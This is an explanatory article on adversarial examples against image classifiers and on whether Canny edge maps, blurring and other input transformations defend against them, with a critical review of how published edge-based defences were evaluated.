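# Canny edge maps and dimensionality reduction as defences against adversarial images

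## Adversarial examples and defences that transform the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint computed pattern to a photograph that a neural network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The result looks the same to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The added pattern, the adversarial image minus the original, is called the perturbation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early instances of such attacks to 1988 and notes that by 2004 researchers had shown adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. It credits two groups with independently working out, in 2013, how to construct such inputs for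 neural networks by following a model's gradient.

Some defences against adversarial examples transform the image and can leave the model unchanged. The defender applies a fixed or random operation, called an input transformation, to every image before classification. JPEG compression is a mild example. Two more drastic ones are the Canny edge map, a black-and-white image that marks where brightness changes sharply, and principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses an image along the few directions in which images vary most and drops the rest. Both discard much of the image in the hope of removing the adversarial perturbation too.

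Small changes to an image can do so much damage because their effects add up across many pixel values. Consider a classifier that computes a score by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding the results. If an attacker raises each value by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072 values, so a shift of about 3% in each moves the score by roughly 96 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions tend to cancel. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that they are close enough for the same thing to happen, and the attack they derived from this idea works on real networks.

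### Budgets and accuracy

An attacker without limits could simply replace the panda with a gibbon. Tests therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Write x for the image and δ for the perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The two usual measures of size are

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

An L∞ budget caps the change to any one pixel value and lets the attacker change all of them. An L2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker may spend on a few pixels or spread thinly over many. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, use ε = 8/255 for L∞ and ε = 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Neither budget contains the other. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives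 an L2 length of about 1.74, well over 0.5, while changing a single value by 0.5 just fits the L2 budget and exceeds the L∞ one about sixteen times over. So a robustness figure means little without its norm and its ε. (Some authors count pixel values from 0 to 255, and their "ε = 8" is the same budget as 8/255.)

The budget must also be small enough that the true label doesn't change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so that no classifier could succeed. Real attackers don't confine themselves to norm-bounded perturbations, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defend the convention because a model that fails against these perturbations will almost certainly fail against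 more realistic ones too.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing this is infeasible for networks of useful size, so papers report the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated budget. The reported figure is an upper bound on strict robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find perturbations that the stated one missed. Clean and robust accuracy should be reported together. The model that led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56% under the strongest attack anyone had run on it at a budget of 8/255.

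### Three attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from the panda paper. Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training drives down, and y the correct label. The gradient of L with respect to x gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the error grows. FGSM takes one step that way:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Every pixel value changes by exactly ε. The method takes little computation, but it is crude because the gradient at x may not accurately predict the loss after a change of that size.

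Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) ).

Here Π projects the image back inside the budget if a step leaves it. PGD-20 means twenty such steps, often from a random starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The conjecture concerns networks whose gradients are informative.

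The C&W attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, drops the fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ),

where g compares the network's score for the correct class with its highest score for any other, and stops being positive once a wrong class has drawn level. A search over the constant c finds the right balance between staying close to the original and changing the label. The attacker can also demand that the wrong class win by a margin, at the price of a larger perturbation.

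FGSM is the weakest of the three attacks, while PGD and C&W are similar in strength. Mądry and colleagues tested all three on a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy, which they had trained on adversarial examples generated during training (adversarial training). Their C&W variant uses Carlini and Wagner's loss inside PGD so that it stays within the perturbation budget. They also built adversarial examples on other networks and tested the first network on them. The table gives the first network's accuracy at ε = 8/255.

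| Attack | Built on the network itself | Built on a second network trained the same way | Built on a copy trained on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD-7 | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD-20 | 45.8% | – | – |
| C&W loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | – |

### What the attacker knows

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to defeat one model also defeats another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. This lets someone attack a model they have never had access to. Transfer is also unreliable. Testing the network in the table only with images built on its ordinary copy would have given a robust accuracy of about 86%, when the true figure is at most 45.8%.

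Attackers differ in how much they have to rely on transfer. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. They defined these levels for detectors of adversarial images, but the levels apply equally well to defences that transform the input. An unaware attacker builds examples against the undefended classifier and does not know that a defence exists. An attacker with knowledge of the design knows which defence is in place and how the system was trained, but lacks the trained parameters. This attacker can train a substitute in the same way, build examples against it, and hope that they transfer to the real system. An attacker with white-box access knows the model, its parameters and the defence.

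Sources define "gray-box" attacks differently. NIST uses the term for any level of attacker knowledge between full and almost none. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses it for an attacker who has the classifier's parameters but is unaware of the defence. A claim of robustness to gray-box attacks may therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

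Security researchers generally assume that an attacker knows how the system works. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a key is public. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets if they are easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. A fixed transformation is hard to replace because the defender must choose another one and usually retrain the classifier. Carlini and colleagues call success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying that case on its own.

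A defence needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed against the whole defended system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds the condition that the attacker starts after the defender has completely specified the defence, and gets another turn if the defender then changes it. Even a sincere attempt at adaptive testing can fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose creators had tried to test them adaptively.

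### Putting a transformation before the classifier

The defended system computes f(t(x)), where x is the image, t is the transformation and f is the classifier. A defender can either put t in front of an existing classifier and leave f unchanged, or retrain f on transformed images. The first option takes less work and may be enough when t is mild. But a classifier trained on colour photographs is unlikely to cope well with line drawings, so retraining is hard to avoid when t produces them.

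Guo and colleagues tested input transformations on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using both existing networks and networks retrained on transformed images. One transformation, image quilting, rebuilds each picture from small patches of clean photographs. With quilting, an existing network correctly classified 30–40% of adversarial images, compared with 76% of clean images without quilting, but its accuracy on clean images fell severely. Retraining on quilted images recovered most of that loss. The retrained network correctly classified about 70% of clean images and 64–66% of adversarial images from four different attacks.

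Retraining taught the network to classify quilted images, but it also produced a different network from the one used to build the attacks. When the same researchers ran the same four attacks on the retrained network, with perturbations of the same average size, accuracy fell to between 31% and 40%, even though the attacks still took no account of the quilting. Roughly 26 to 34 percentage points of the apparent protection had come from the attacker targeting the wrong network.

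### Removing a perturbation and excluding every perturbation

Results like these invite two different questions, and the literature often runs them together.

- **Removal.** Take a perturbation δ that someone made without regard to t. Is t(x + δ) close to t(x)?
- **Exclusion.** Is the system free of any δ within the budget for which f(t(x + δ)) is wrong?

Removal concerns only the particular perturbations that an attack on some other system produced, while exclusion concerns all perturbations. The answers to the two questions can be very different, as a toy example shows. Let an "image" consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each measured from its average, and let f answer "cat" whenever x₁ + 3x₂ is above zero. Let t set x₂ to zero. The image (0.2, 0.1) scores 0.5 without t and 0.2 with it, so f answers "cat" in both cases.

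An attacker who has an L2 budget of 0.25 and doesn't know about t follows the gradient of f, which points mostly along x₂, and subtracts about (0.08, 0.24). The plain classifier's score drops to roughly −0.3, and its answer is wrong. With t in place, t removes most of the perturbation, so the score is 0.12 and the answer is right. An attacker with the same budget who knows about t subtracts (0.25, 0) instead. This perturbation lies entirely in the part of the image that t keeps, so t removes none of it, the score falls to −0.05, and the answer is wrong.

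Only exclusion matters for security against an informed attacker, because that attacker chooses δ after the defender has chosen t. The attacker need not use perturbations aimed elsewhere, so how t treats them is irrelevant. If t mapped every allowed x + δ to the same output as x, removal would amount to exclusion, and the defence would be secure for every image x that f(t(x)) classifies correctly. Even if t does this for a sample of FGSM images, it may not do so for every perturbation within the budget.

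Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a system's obscurity to an attack as the average loss under the worst perturbation of each image within the budget, minus the average loss under the perturbations that the attack found. They single out the practice of building adversarial examples on the plain classifier and testing them on the version that applies the transformation t first. Under this test, a system that has many adversarial examples can still look robust if its weaknesses differ from those of the plain classifier.

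Their measurements suggest that this is common. On ImageNet, at an L∞ budget of 2/255, a defence that runs each image through a denoiser kept 75% accuracy under the original kind of evaluation but 0% under their stronger attack. PixelDefend, which also cleans up the image first, fell from 75% to under 10% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the same comparison and at the same budget, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues started at only 47% but barely changed, so the original evaluations ranked the defences in the wrong order.

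Testing whether a transformation removes adversarial perturbations is useful because some attackers are unaware of the defence, and a transformation that fails even against them needs no further testing. Many papers stop at this test, partly because FGSM, PGD and C&W need the gradient of the system under attack, and many transformations, including edge detection, do not supply a useful one. These attacks fail when run naively on f(t(x)), which makes the defence look strong. But the lack of a useful gradient does not reduce the set of perturbations that would fool the system. The attack by Uesato and colleagues estimated the slope from small random changes to the input instead of computing a gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real transformation on the forward pass and a differentiable approximation on the backward pass, which gives the attacker a usable gradient.

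## Building a classifier on Canny edge maps

The Canny edge detector, which John Canny published in 1986, turns a photograph into a line drawing with white edges on a black background. Canny designed it to find the real edges and few false ones, place each edge accurately and mark it only once. The drawing leaves out colour and shading, and keeps surface detail only where it is sharp enough to count as an edge. A perturbation affects a classifier built on these drawings only if it adds, removes or moves white pixels. Whether a small perturbation can do that depends on how the algorithm decides which pixels are white.

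### From a photograph to an edge map

The algorithm starts from a greyscale image with values from 0 to 255 and blurs it. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbourhood, with weights that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve:

w(u, v) ∝ exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²).

Here u and v are the horizontal and vertical distances from the pixel, and σ is the width of the blur. A wider blur removes more noise, but it also removes fine lines and shifts the remaining edges a little.

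The next step measures how fast the brightness changes at each pixel, using two grids of weights called Sobel kernels:

```
       −1  0  1               −1 −2 −1
Kx  =  −2  0  2        Ky  =   0  0  0
       −1  0  1                1  2  1
```

Multiplying a pixel and its eight neighbours by the weights in Kx and adding the products gives the horizontal gradient, Gx. The same operation with Ky gives the vertical gradient, Gy. The overall strength of the change is

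G = √(Gx² + Gy²),

and the proportion of Gy to Gx gives its direction, which runs across the edge. Where an area of brightness 100 meets an area of brightness 140 along a vertical line, Gx beside the line is 4 × 40 = 160. In general, a clean vertical or horizontal step of h grey levels has a gradient of 4h.

Gradients are high in a band around each edge, so the algorithm thins the band to a line using non-maximum suppression. It keeps a pixel only if its gradient is larger than those of its two neighbours across the edge. This step has no settings to adjust, but it is sensitive to small changes in the image. At a sharp vertical edge, the pixels immediately to the left and right of the boundary have equal gradients, so a change of one grey level can determine which of them the algorithm keeps.

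The algorithm then sorts the remaining pixels using two thresholds. It marks pixels above the upper threshold as strong edges and pixels between the thresholds as weak edges, and discards the rest. The last step, hysteresis, keeps a weak pixel only if a chain of neighbouring edge pixels connects it to a strong one. Faint parts of a real outline usually connect to clearer parts, while noise tends to produce isolated specks.

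A common choice of thresholds is 100 and 200, which correspond to steps of 25 and 50 grey levels if there is no blur. High thresholds leave only bold outlines, which are stable but may omit the parts that tell one object from another. Low thresholds keep those parts but also let in noise. If the gap between the thresholds is wide, a few strong pixels can determine whether a long faint contour is kept.

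Choosing thresholds by hand is awkward because no single pair suits every image. *Context-Aware Image Denoising with Auto-Threshold Canny Edge Detection to Suppress Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Jalalpour and Feng, 2021) uses a version of the detector that derives both thresholds from the image's gradients, based on how often pure noise would produce an edge of a given strength. This avoids manual tuning, but an attacker who changes the image can also shift the thresholds.

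Anyone reproducing an edge defence needs to know its blur, gradient formula and thresholds, because the name "Canny" alone doesn't specify them. OpenCV, an image-processing library, leaves the blurring to the user and by default replaces the square root above with the sum |Gx| + |Gy|, which is faster to compute but gives diagonal edges more weight. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) studies what networks learn from edges and brightness changes. It trained a network on OpenCV maps with thresholds of 100 and 200, but to test other networks on edge maps, it blurred the images with σ = 1 and set the thresholds to about 89 and 230.

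### How far a small perturbation can move a gradient

The kernels can be used to calculate how much an attacker can change. The figures below have not been measured on any classifier, and the first ones leave out the blur.

The absolute values of the weights in Kx add up to 8. An attacker who shifts each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, as in the attack on a linear classifier, therefore raises Gx by 8ε. The usual limit in tests on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, so Gx can change by up to 64.

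The step from 100 to 140 has a gradient of 160. If the attacker brightens the dark side by 8 and darkens the bright side by 8, the step shrinks from 40 grey levels to 24 and its gradient falls to 96. If Canny's lower threshold is 100, the edge vanishes. A single perturbation erases the whole edge, because every pixel on a given side needs the same change.

The attacker can also create edges. A faint step of 10 grey levels has a gradient of 40 and doesn't appear in the map. Darkening its dark side and brightening its bright side raises the gradient to 104, which makes it a weak edge. It then appears only if it joins a strong edge, so hysteresis gives some protection here.

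At this budget, a horizontal gradient below 36 cannot reach the lower threshold and one above 164 cannot fall below it. Everything in between, which covers steps of 9 to 41 grey levels, is open to change. (An attacker who pushes at an angle between the two axes can move the full strength G slightly further, by up to √80 · ε, or about 72.)

Hysteresis can also help the attacker. A long outline might have a gradient of 150 almost everywhere and 230 at a few pixels. Only those few pixels keep the outline in the map. With a budget of 4, the attacker can lower each of them to 198, just under the upper threshold, and the entire outline disappears, including stretches that the attacker did not change.

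A perturbation of ordinary size can change part of the edge map, so edge detection alone doesn't guarantee that the classifier receives the same input before and after an attack. This doesn't show that the classifier's output will change, since a network may still recognise a cat with half an ear missing from the map.

### Why smoothing does not change the worst case

Canny put the blur first to suppress noise, and this works well when the noise is random. Suppose every pixel shifts by +8 or −8 at random. The contributions to Gx mostly cancel, and the typical change (one standard deviation) is 8 × √12, or about 28. Blurring first with σ = 1 cuts this to about 9. The blur also weakens the edge, but by much less.

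| Vertical step of 40 grey levels | No blur | σ = 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the edge | 160 | 103 |
| Typical change from random noise of ±8 | 28 (17% of the edge) | 9 (9%) |
| Largest change an attacker can make with ε = 8 | 64 (40%) | 41 (40%) |

The attacker's share stays at 40%, and it would stay there for any σ. Blurring an image and then applying Kx is the same as applying one wider kernel. Its weights are positive to the right of the pixel and negative to the left, and the two sides mirror each other in size. Let S be the sum of all the weights, ignoring signs. A step of height h, with flat areas on both sides, produces a gradient of h · S/2, because the extra brightness lies on one side only. The attacker can use both sides and moves the gradient by up to ε · S. The ratio is

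(ε · S) / (h · S/2) = 2ε / h.

S, the only quantity that depended on the width of the blur, cancels because the best perturbation is a step edge of height 2ε facing the other way, and a blur weakens both steps by the same factor.

If the defender adds the blur but keeps the thresholds at 100 and 200, false edges become harder to create, because the attacker can now add only 41, but real edges become easier to erase. The example edge is now at 103, so a budget of one grey level takes it below 100. Lowering the thresholds in proportion to the blur restores the original balance.

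The calculation assumes an ideal edge. In a crowded photograph, several edges may lie within the width of one blur, and the attacker may not be able to perturb each of them as needed. High contrast reliably helps the defender, because the same budget changes the gradient by only 8% for a step of 200 grey levels. An edge-based classifier is therefore most likely to resist attack when it can recognise objects from their high-contrast outlines alone.

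### Shape, texture and what networks rely on

The usual argument for edge maps is that they discard texture and keep outlines. A small perturbation can alter fine patterns such as fur, grass and fabric, but it cannot easily redraw a large structure such as an outline. If ordinary networks recognise objects by texture, this would explain why faint perturbations fool them, and forcing them to use shape should make them more robust.

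Much of this argument goes back to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the standard type of image classifier and applies small learned filters across the picture. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had people and networks classify them. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN.

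Geirhos and colleagues also tested people and networks on Canny edge maps of 160 ordinary object images. People did far better, but the researchers point out that the networks had never seen line drawings in training, so the comparison is not a clean test of shape against texture.

They then retrained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the style of a random painting replaces each image's own texture. The share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%, and the network coped better with noise, changes of contrast and every other distortion they tried except blurring. But these distortions don't depend on the network's weaknesses, whereas an adversarial perturbation is computed from them. The experiment is therefore evidence that relying on shape protects against bad image quality, but not that it protects against an attacker.

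In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the claim of a texture bias. They find three faults with the mixed images and the way people responded to them. The texture wasn't pure, because it included pieces of outline. It also filled the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture than shape to use. Finally, the people in the study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

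Burgert and colleagues used 800 images in 16 classes and removed one kind of information at a time, instead of setting two kinds against each other. To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces and largely preserves edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into squares and shuffled them. They used a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt the shapes of parts. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each model kept.

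| | Texture weakened | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

On this evidence, an ordinary CNN relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. But by the study's own measures, the smoothing filter removed only about half of the texture, so a network that kept 80% of its accuracy may still have been using the rest. Shuffling also adds artificial lines at the borders of the squares. Still, if networks depend heavily on local shape and adversarial perturbations fool them anyway, texture cannot fully explain their vulnerability, and it is less clear that discarding texture would protect them.

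The features a network relies on also vary with the task. Burgert and colleagues found that CNNs trained on medical images depended less on shape and more on colour than CNNs trained on everyday photographs, although the results differed considerably between medical datasets. The accuracy lost by keeping only edges may therefore be small for some tasks and large for others.

Kihara and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost on ImageNet when Canny maps replace photographs. A ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, reached 73.9% accuracy when trained and tested on photographs, and 55.8% when trained and tested on Canny maps. So edge maps carry enough information to separate 1,000 classes fairly well, though accuracy is 18 percentage points lower. Without retraining, the network trained on photographs reached only 10.8% on Canny maps.

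They also compared several ways of training a ResNet-34 that takes photographs as input. The results are direct evidence on whether a preference for shape brings adversarial robustness. One network learned from both ordinary and stylised images, and another learned partly by imitating the outputs of the network trained on Canny maps. The last column summarises accuracy under PGD at budgets from 0 to 1/255, and higher scores mean greater robustness.

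| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on Canny maps | Shape answers on mixed images | PGD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 10.8% | 21% | 6.2 |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 72.2% | 25.8% | 43% | 6.5 |
| Imitating a Canny-trained network | 71.2% | – | 27% | 7.5 |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 4.4% | 57% | 24.1 |

Training on stylised images doubled the share of shape answers and more than doubled accuracy on Canny maps, but it barely changed robustness to PGD. Adversarial training produced by far the most robust network, which also gave shape answers most often but was the worst of those tested on line drawings. It seems that training for robustness can produce a preference for shape, but training for a preference for shape doesn't produce robustness. Very fine-grained noise reduced the accuracy of the network that imitated a Canny-trained one by 35.5 percentage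 points, compared with 29.6 for the ordinary network. These results are evidence against the idea that shape is robust in itself, but they don't show how a classifier that sees only edge maps would perform, because all these networks saw photographs when tested.

### Four ways to use the edges

The most radical design, used by EdgeNetRob, gives the classifier only the edge map, which it produces with a hardened version of the algorithm called Robust Canny. A milder design, which Ali Borji has tried, keeps the photograph and adds the edge map as an extra input channel alongside red, green and blue. A third uses the map only to guide smoothing. The defender blurs flat areas heavily and areas around edges lightly, then passes the resulting photograph to an existing classifier. The last builds edge detection into the network as a separate branch, whose output is combined with the ordinary features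 shortly before the final decision.

If the classifier sees only edges, a perturbation can work only by changing the edge map. If the edge map is added as an extra channel or branch, the classifier still receives the photograph directly, so an attacker can ignore the edges. Edge-guided smoothing also gives the classifier a full photograph, so any perturbation that survives the blur reaches it.

### Tests with attacks that ignore the edge step

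To interpret a robustness test of an edge-based classifier, a reader needs to know whether the tester perturbed the photograph or the edge map, and which model's gradient the tester used to compute the perturbation. Papers don't always state this clearly.

Kansana, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise*, report some of the largest gains. They used brain scans with and without tumours, and 1,823 chest X-rays in three classes (normal, viral and COVID-19). They trained six networks on the original images and again on Canny maps with thresholds of 100 and 200, then attacked each with FGSM. The attack budget was 0.015 for the brain scans, or about 4 grey levels out of 255. They don't give the budget for the X-rays. Each cell shows accuracy before and after the attack.

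| Network | Brain scans, original | Brain scans, edges | X-rays, original | X-rays, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 97% → 56% | 95% → 86% | 92% → 68% | 94% → 91% |
| ResNet50 | 79% → 67% | 82% → 66% | 75% → 30% | 87% → 82% |
| VGG16 | 85% → 22% | 77% → 73% | 89% → 12% | 86% → 72% |
| VGG19 | 85% → 20% | 77% → 68% | 87% → 13% | 87% → 72% |
| InceptionV3 | 94% → 11% | 89% → 29% | 95% → 7% | 90% → 55% |
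| DenseNet | 93% → 8% | 84% → 40% | 93% → 8% | 86% → 52% |

The edge versions did better under attack in eleven of the twelve comparisons, often by a wide margin. ResNet50 on the brain scans was the exception. Retraining the small CNN on both clean and attacked brain scans raised its accuracy under a fresh attack from 56% to 74% on the originals and from 86% to 91% on the edge maps.

However, Kansana and colleagues seem to have added the noise in their edge tests to the finished edge map. They don't say so outright, but they describe converting the whole dataset to edges and then introducing the perturbation, and one of their figures shows an edge map beside an adversarial version generated with the edge-trained network. If so, the gradient came from the edge-trained network, and the attack never had to pass through the Canny algorithm.

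This attack is unrealistic, because an attacker supplies a photograph or a scan and the defender computes the edge map afterwards. A genuine Canny map contains only 0s and 1s, whereas a map with FGSM noise at 0.015 contains values such as 0.015 and 0.985. The defender could remove this noise completely by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. The table therefore shows how well networks trained on line drawings tolerate faint grey noise. It provides little evidence about whether edge extraction removes a perturbation from the original image, and none about whether an attacker could find one that survives extraction.

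A more relevant observation in the same paper points the other way. Kansana and colleagues added FGSM noise to brain scans at a budget of 0.04 and then extracted the edges. The noise was barely visible in the scans but much more visible in the edge maps. This fits the calculation above, since 0.04 is about 10 grey levels and can change a Sobel gradient by about 82. They don't report how accurately edge-trained networks classify these maps, which is the result a defender would most want.

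Using noise built on another network would not settle the question either, because that noise may transfer badly. In their tests, FGSM noise built on the small CNN cut that network's accuracy on the original scans from 97% to 50% but changed the accuracy of the other five networks by at most one percentage point.

Wang and colleagues did attack the photographs, building adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet images against two undefended classifiers, Inception-v3 and ResNet50. They used DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point at which the label changes and steps just past it, and a repeated version of FGSM. They state no attack budget. The attacker does not know about the defence, which uses an edge map to choose how strongly to blur each part of the picture. The table shows how many adversarial images each classifier then labelled correctly. The two versions of the defence differ in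 a setting that controls how strong an edge must be to count.

| Treatment of the image | Inception-v3, DeepFool | Inception-v3, repeated FGSM | ResNet50, DeepFool | ResNet50, repeated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| JPEG compression | 88.5% | 35.8% | 91.4% | 38.0% |
| Uniform Gaussian blur | 88.3% | 76.5% | 88.7% | 77.2% |
| Edge-guided blur, faint edges count | 92.0% | 70.5% | 90.9% | 69.8% |
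| Edge-guided blur, only strong edges count | 90.4% | 81.9% | 87.8% | 78.7% |

Blurring alone accounts for most of the recovered accuracy. With the best setting for each attack, the edge map adds 1.5 to 5.5 percentage points over a uniform blur. But a defender has to choose one setting without knowing which attack to expect. Counting faint edges helps against DeepFool but does worse than a uniform blur against repeated FGSM. Counting only strong edges gives a smaller but more even benefit, with a slight loss in one of the four columns. Adding a colour-reduction step raised the best result against DeepFool to 94.1%.

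These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The scores for edge-guided blur match the peaks of the researchers' tuning experiments, so they seem to have chosen the settings using the same images on which they report results. They give no accuracy on unaltered images, so we don't know how much the blur reduces it. DeepFool is also easy for any transformation to counter, because it stops just beyond the point where the label changes and a slight disturbance can restore the original label. Even JPEG compression reverses most of the label changes it causes.

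In *Edge Detectors Can Make Deep Convolutional Neural Networks More Robust*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built edge detection into the network. They added a branch with four learnable kernels that resemble Sobel kernels, one each for horizontal, vertical and the two diagonal edges. The branch stacks two or three layers of these kernels, then sets each value to 1 if it reaches a fixed share (60% or 80%) of the largest value in its channel, and to 0 otherwise. This is simpler than Canny's algorithm, which also thins lines and applies hysteresis. The binary features join those of an ordinary network, VGG16 or ResNet34, just before the final layers.

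Here too, Ding and colleagues added the perturbation to the photograph and took the gradient from the defended network, but only from part of it. A threshold has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and they left it at zero, so the attacks worked through the ordinary features and did not deliberately target the edge branch. The following results are the best of five runs on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and eight steps for PGD.

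| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 83.7% | 28.6% | 1.9% |
| VGG16 with edge branch | 83.0% | 45.6% | 8.1% |
| ResNet34 | 79.2% | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| ResNet34 with edge branch | 74.6% | 14.9% | 1.0% |

VGG16's accuracy gain falls from 17 percentage points under FGSM to 6 under PGD, and neither network keeps a useful level of accuracy, even though the attacker makes no attempt to disturb the edges. The pattern was similar on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the branch raised VGG16's accuracy under PGD from 3.6% to 15.5% at a budget of 80/255. The branch barely changes the results for the C&W attack. These results have no percentage signs and may be perturbation sizes rather than accuracies, but the benefit is small either way.

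Ding and colleagues also built FGSM attacks with two substitutes for the missing gradient. The first treats the threshold as if it passed its input through unchanged. This made the attack much weaker, and VGG16 with the branch kept 64.2% accuracy. The second replaces the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve and left accuracy at 44.9%, almost the same as when the attack ignores the branch. But the printed formula for this curve slopes downwards where the threshold steps up. If the code matches the formula, the attack pushed the edge features the wrong way, and a correct version might do more damage.

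Some of the reported accuracies are higher on attacked images than on clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, VGG16 with the branch scores 31.9% under FGSM and 30.0% on clean test images. ResNet34 with the branch scores 91.6% on CIFAR-10 images with random noise and 74.6% on clean ones. An attack should not improve accuracy, so the attacked and clean figures probably come from different sets of images, perhaps including some used in training. It is therefore safer to compare networks under the same attack than to compare clean and attacked accuracy.

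In the most informative part of the paper, Ding and colleagues counted how many of the network's binary edge features changed under FGSM. For several Tiny ImageNet pictures at a budget of 16/255, at most one did. The earlier calculation would predict this, because a threshold at 60% or 80% of the maximum keeps only the strongest edges, which are the hardest for a small perturbation to move. Removing the threshold lowered VGG16's accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 from 45.6% to 40.6%.

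However, stable edges did not always prevent misclassification. In the CIFAR-10 examples, ResNet34 with the branch classified the pictures correctly at a perturbation budget of 12/255 but wrongly at 16/255, even though no edge feature had changed in most of them. The errors must have come through the ordinary features, which still depend on the whole photograph.

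## Attacking through transformations that give no useful gradient

Edge detectors give no useful gradient, and neither do several milder transformations. Researchers learned how to get past this obstacle by attacking the milder ones.

### Defences that are hard to differentiate

Guo and colleagues tested four other transformations on ImageNet besides image quilting. JPEG compression, at quality 75 out of 100, discards fine detail. Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels. Cropping takes 30 small pieces from different parts of the picture, enlarges each one and averages the network's predictions. Total variance minimisation keeps each pixel value with a probability of one half, throws the rest away, and fills the gaps with the smoothest picture that agrees with what remains. In symbols, it looks for the image z that minimises

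(distance between z and x at the kept pixels) + λ · TV(z),

where TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and λ sets how much smoothness counts. For quilting, they used a library of a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels, and in most of the tests the method chose at random among the ten closest matches.

Guo and colleagues claim that their best defence eliminates 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. The gray-box attacker has access to the network being tested, while the black-box attacker has access only to an ordinary network. Neither attacker accounts for the transformation.

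Guo and colleagues had reason to expect that even an attacker who knew about their defence would struggle. They considered a median filter a weak remedy because an attacker can compute a gradient through it. This is harder with quilting, which makes a discrete choice of patch, and with total variance minimisation, which solves a problem that changes with every random selection of pixels. Randomness also means that one perturbation has to work for the whole range of pictures the defence might produce. They concluded that a strong transformation should be both random and non-differentiable, and they counted this as an advantage over adversarial training, which leaves the network differentiable.

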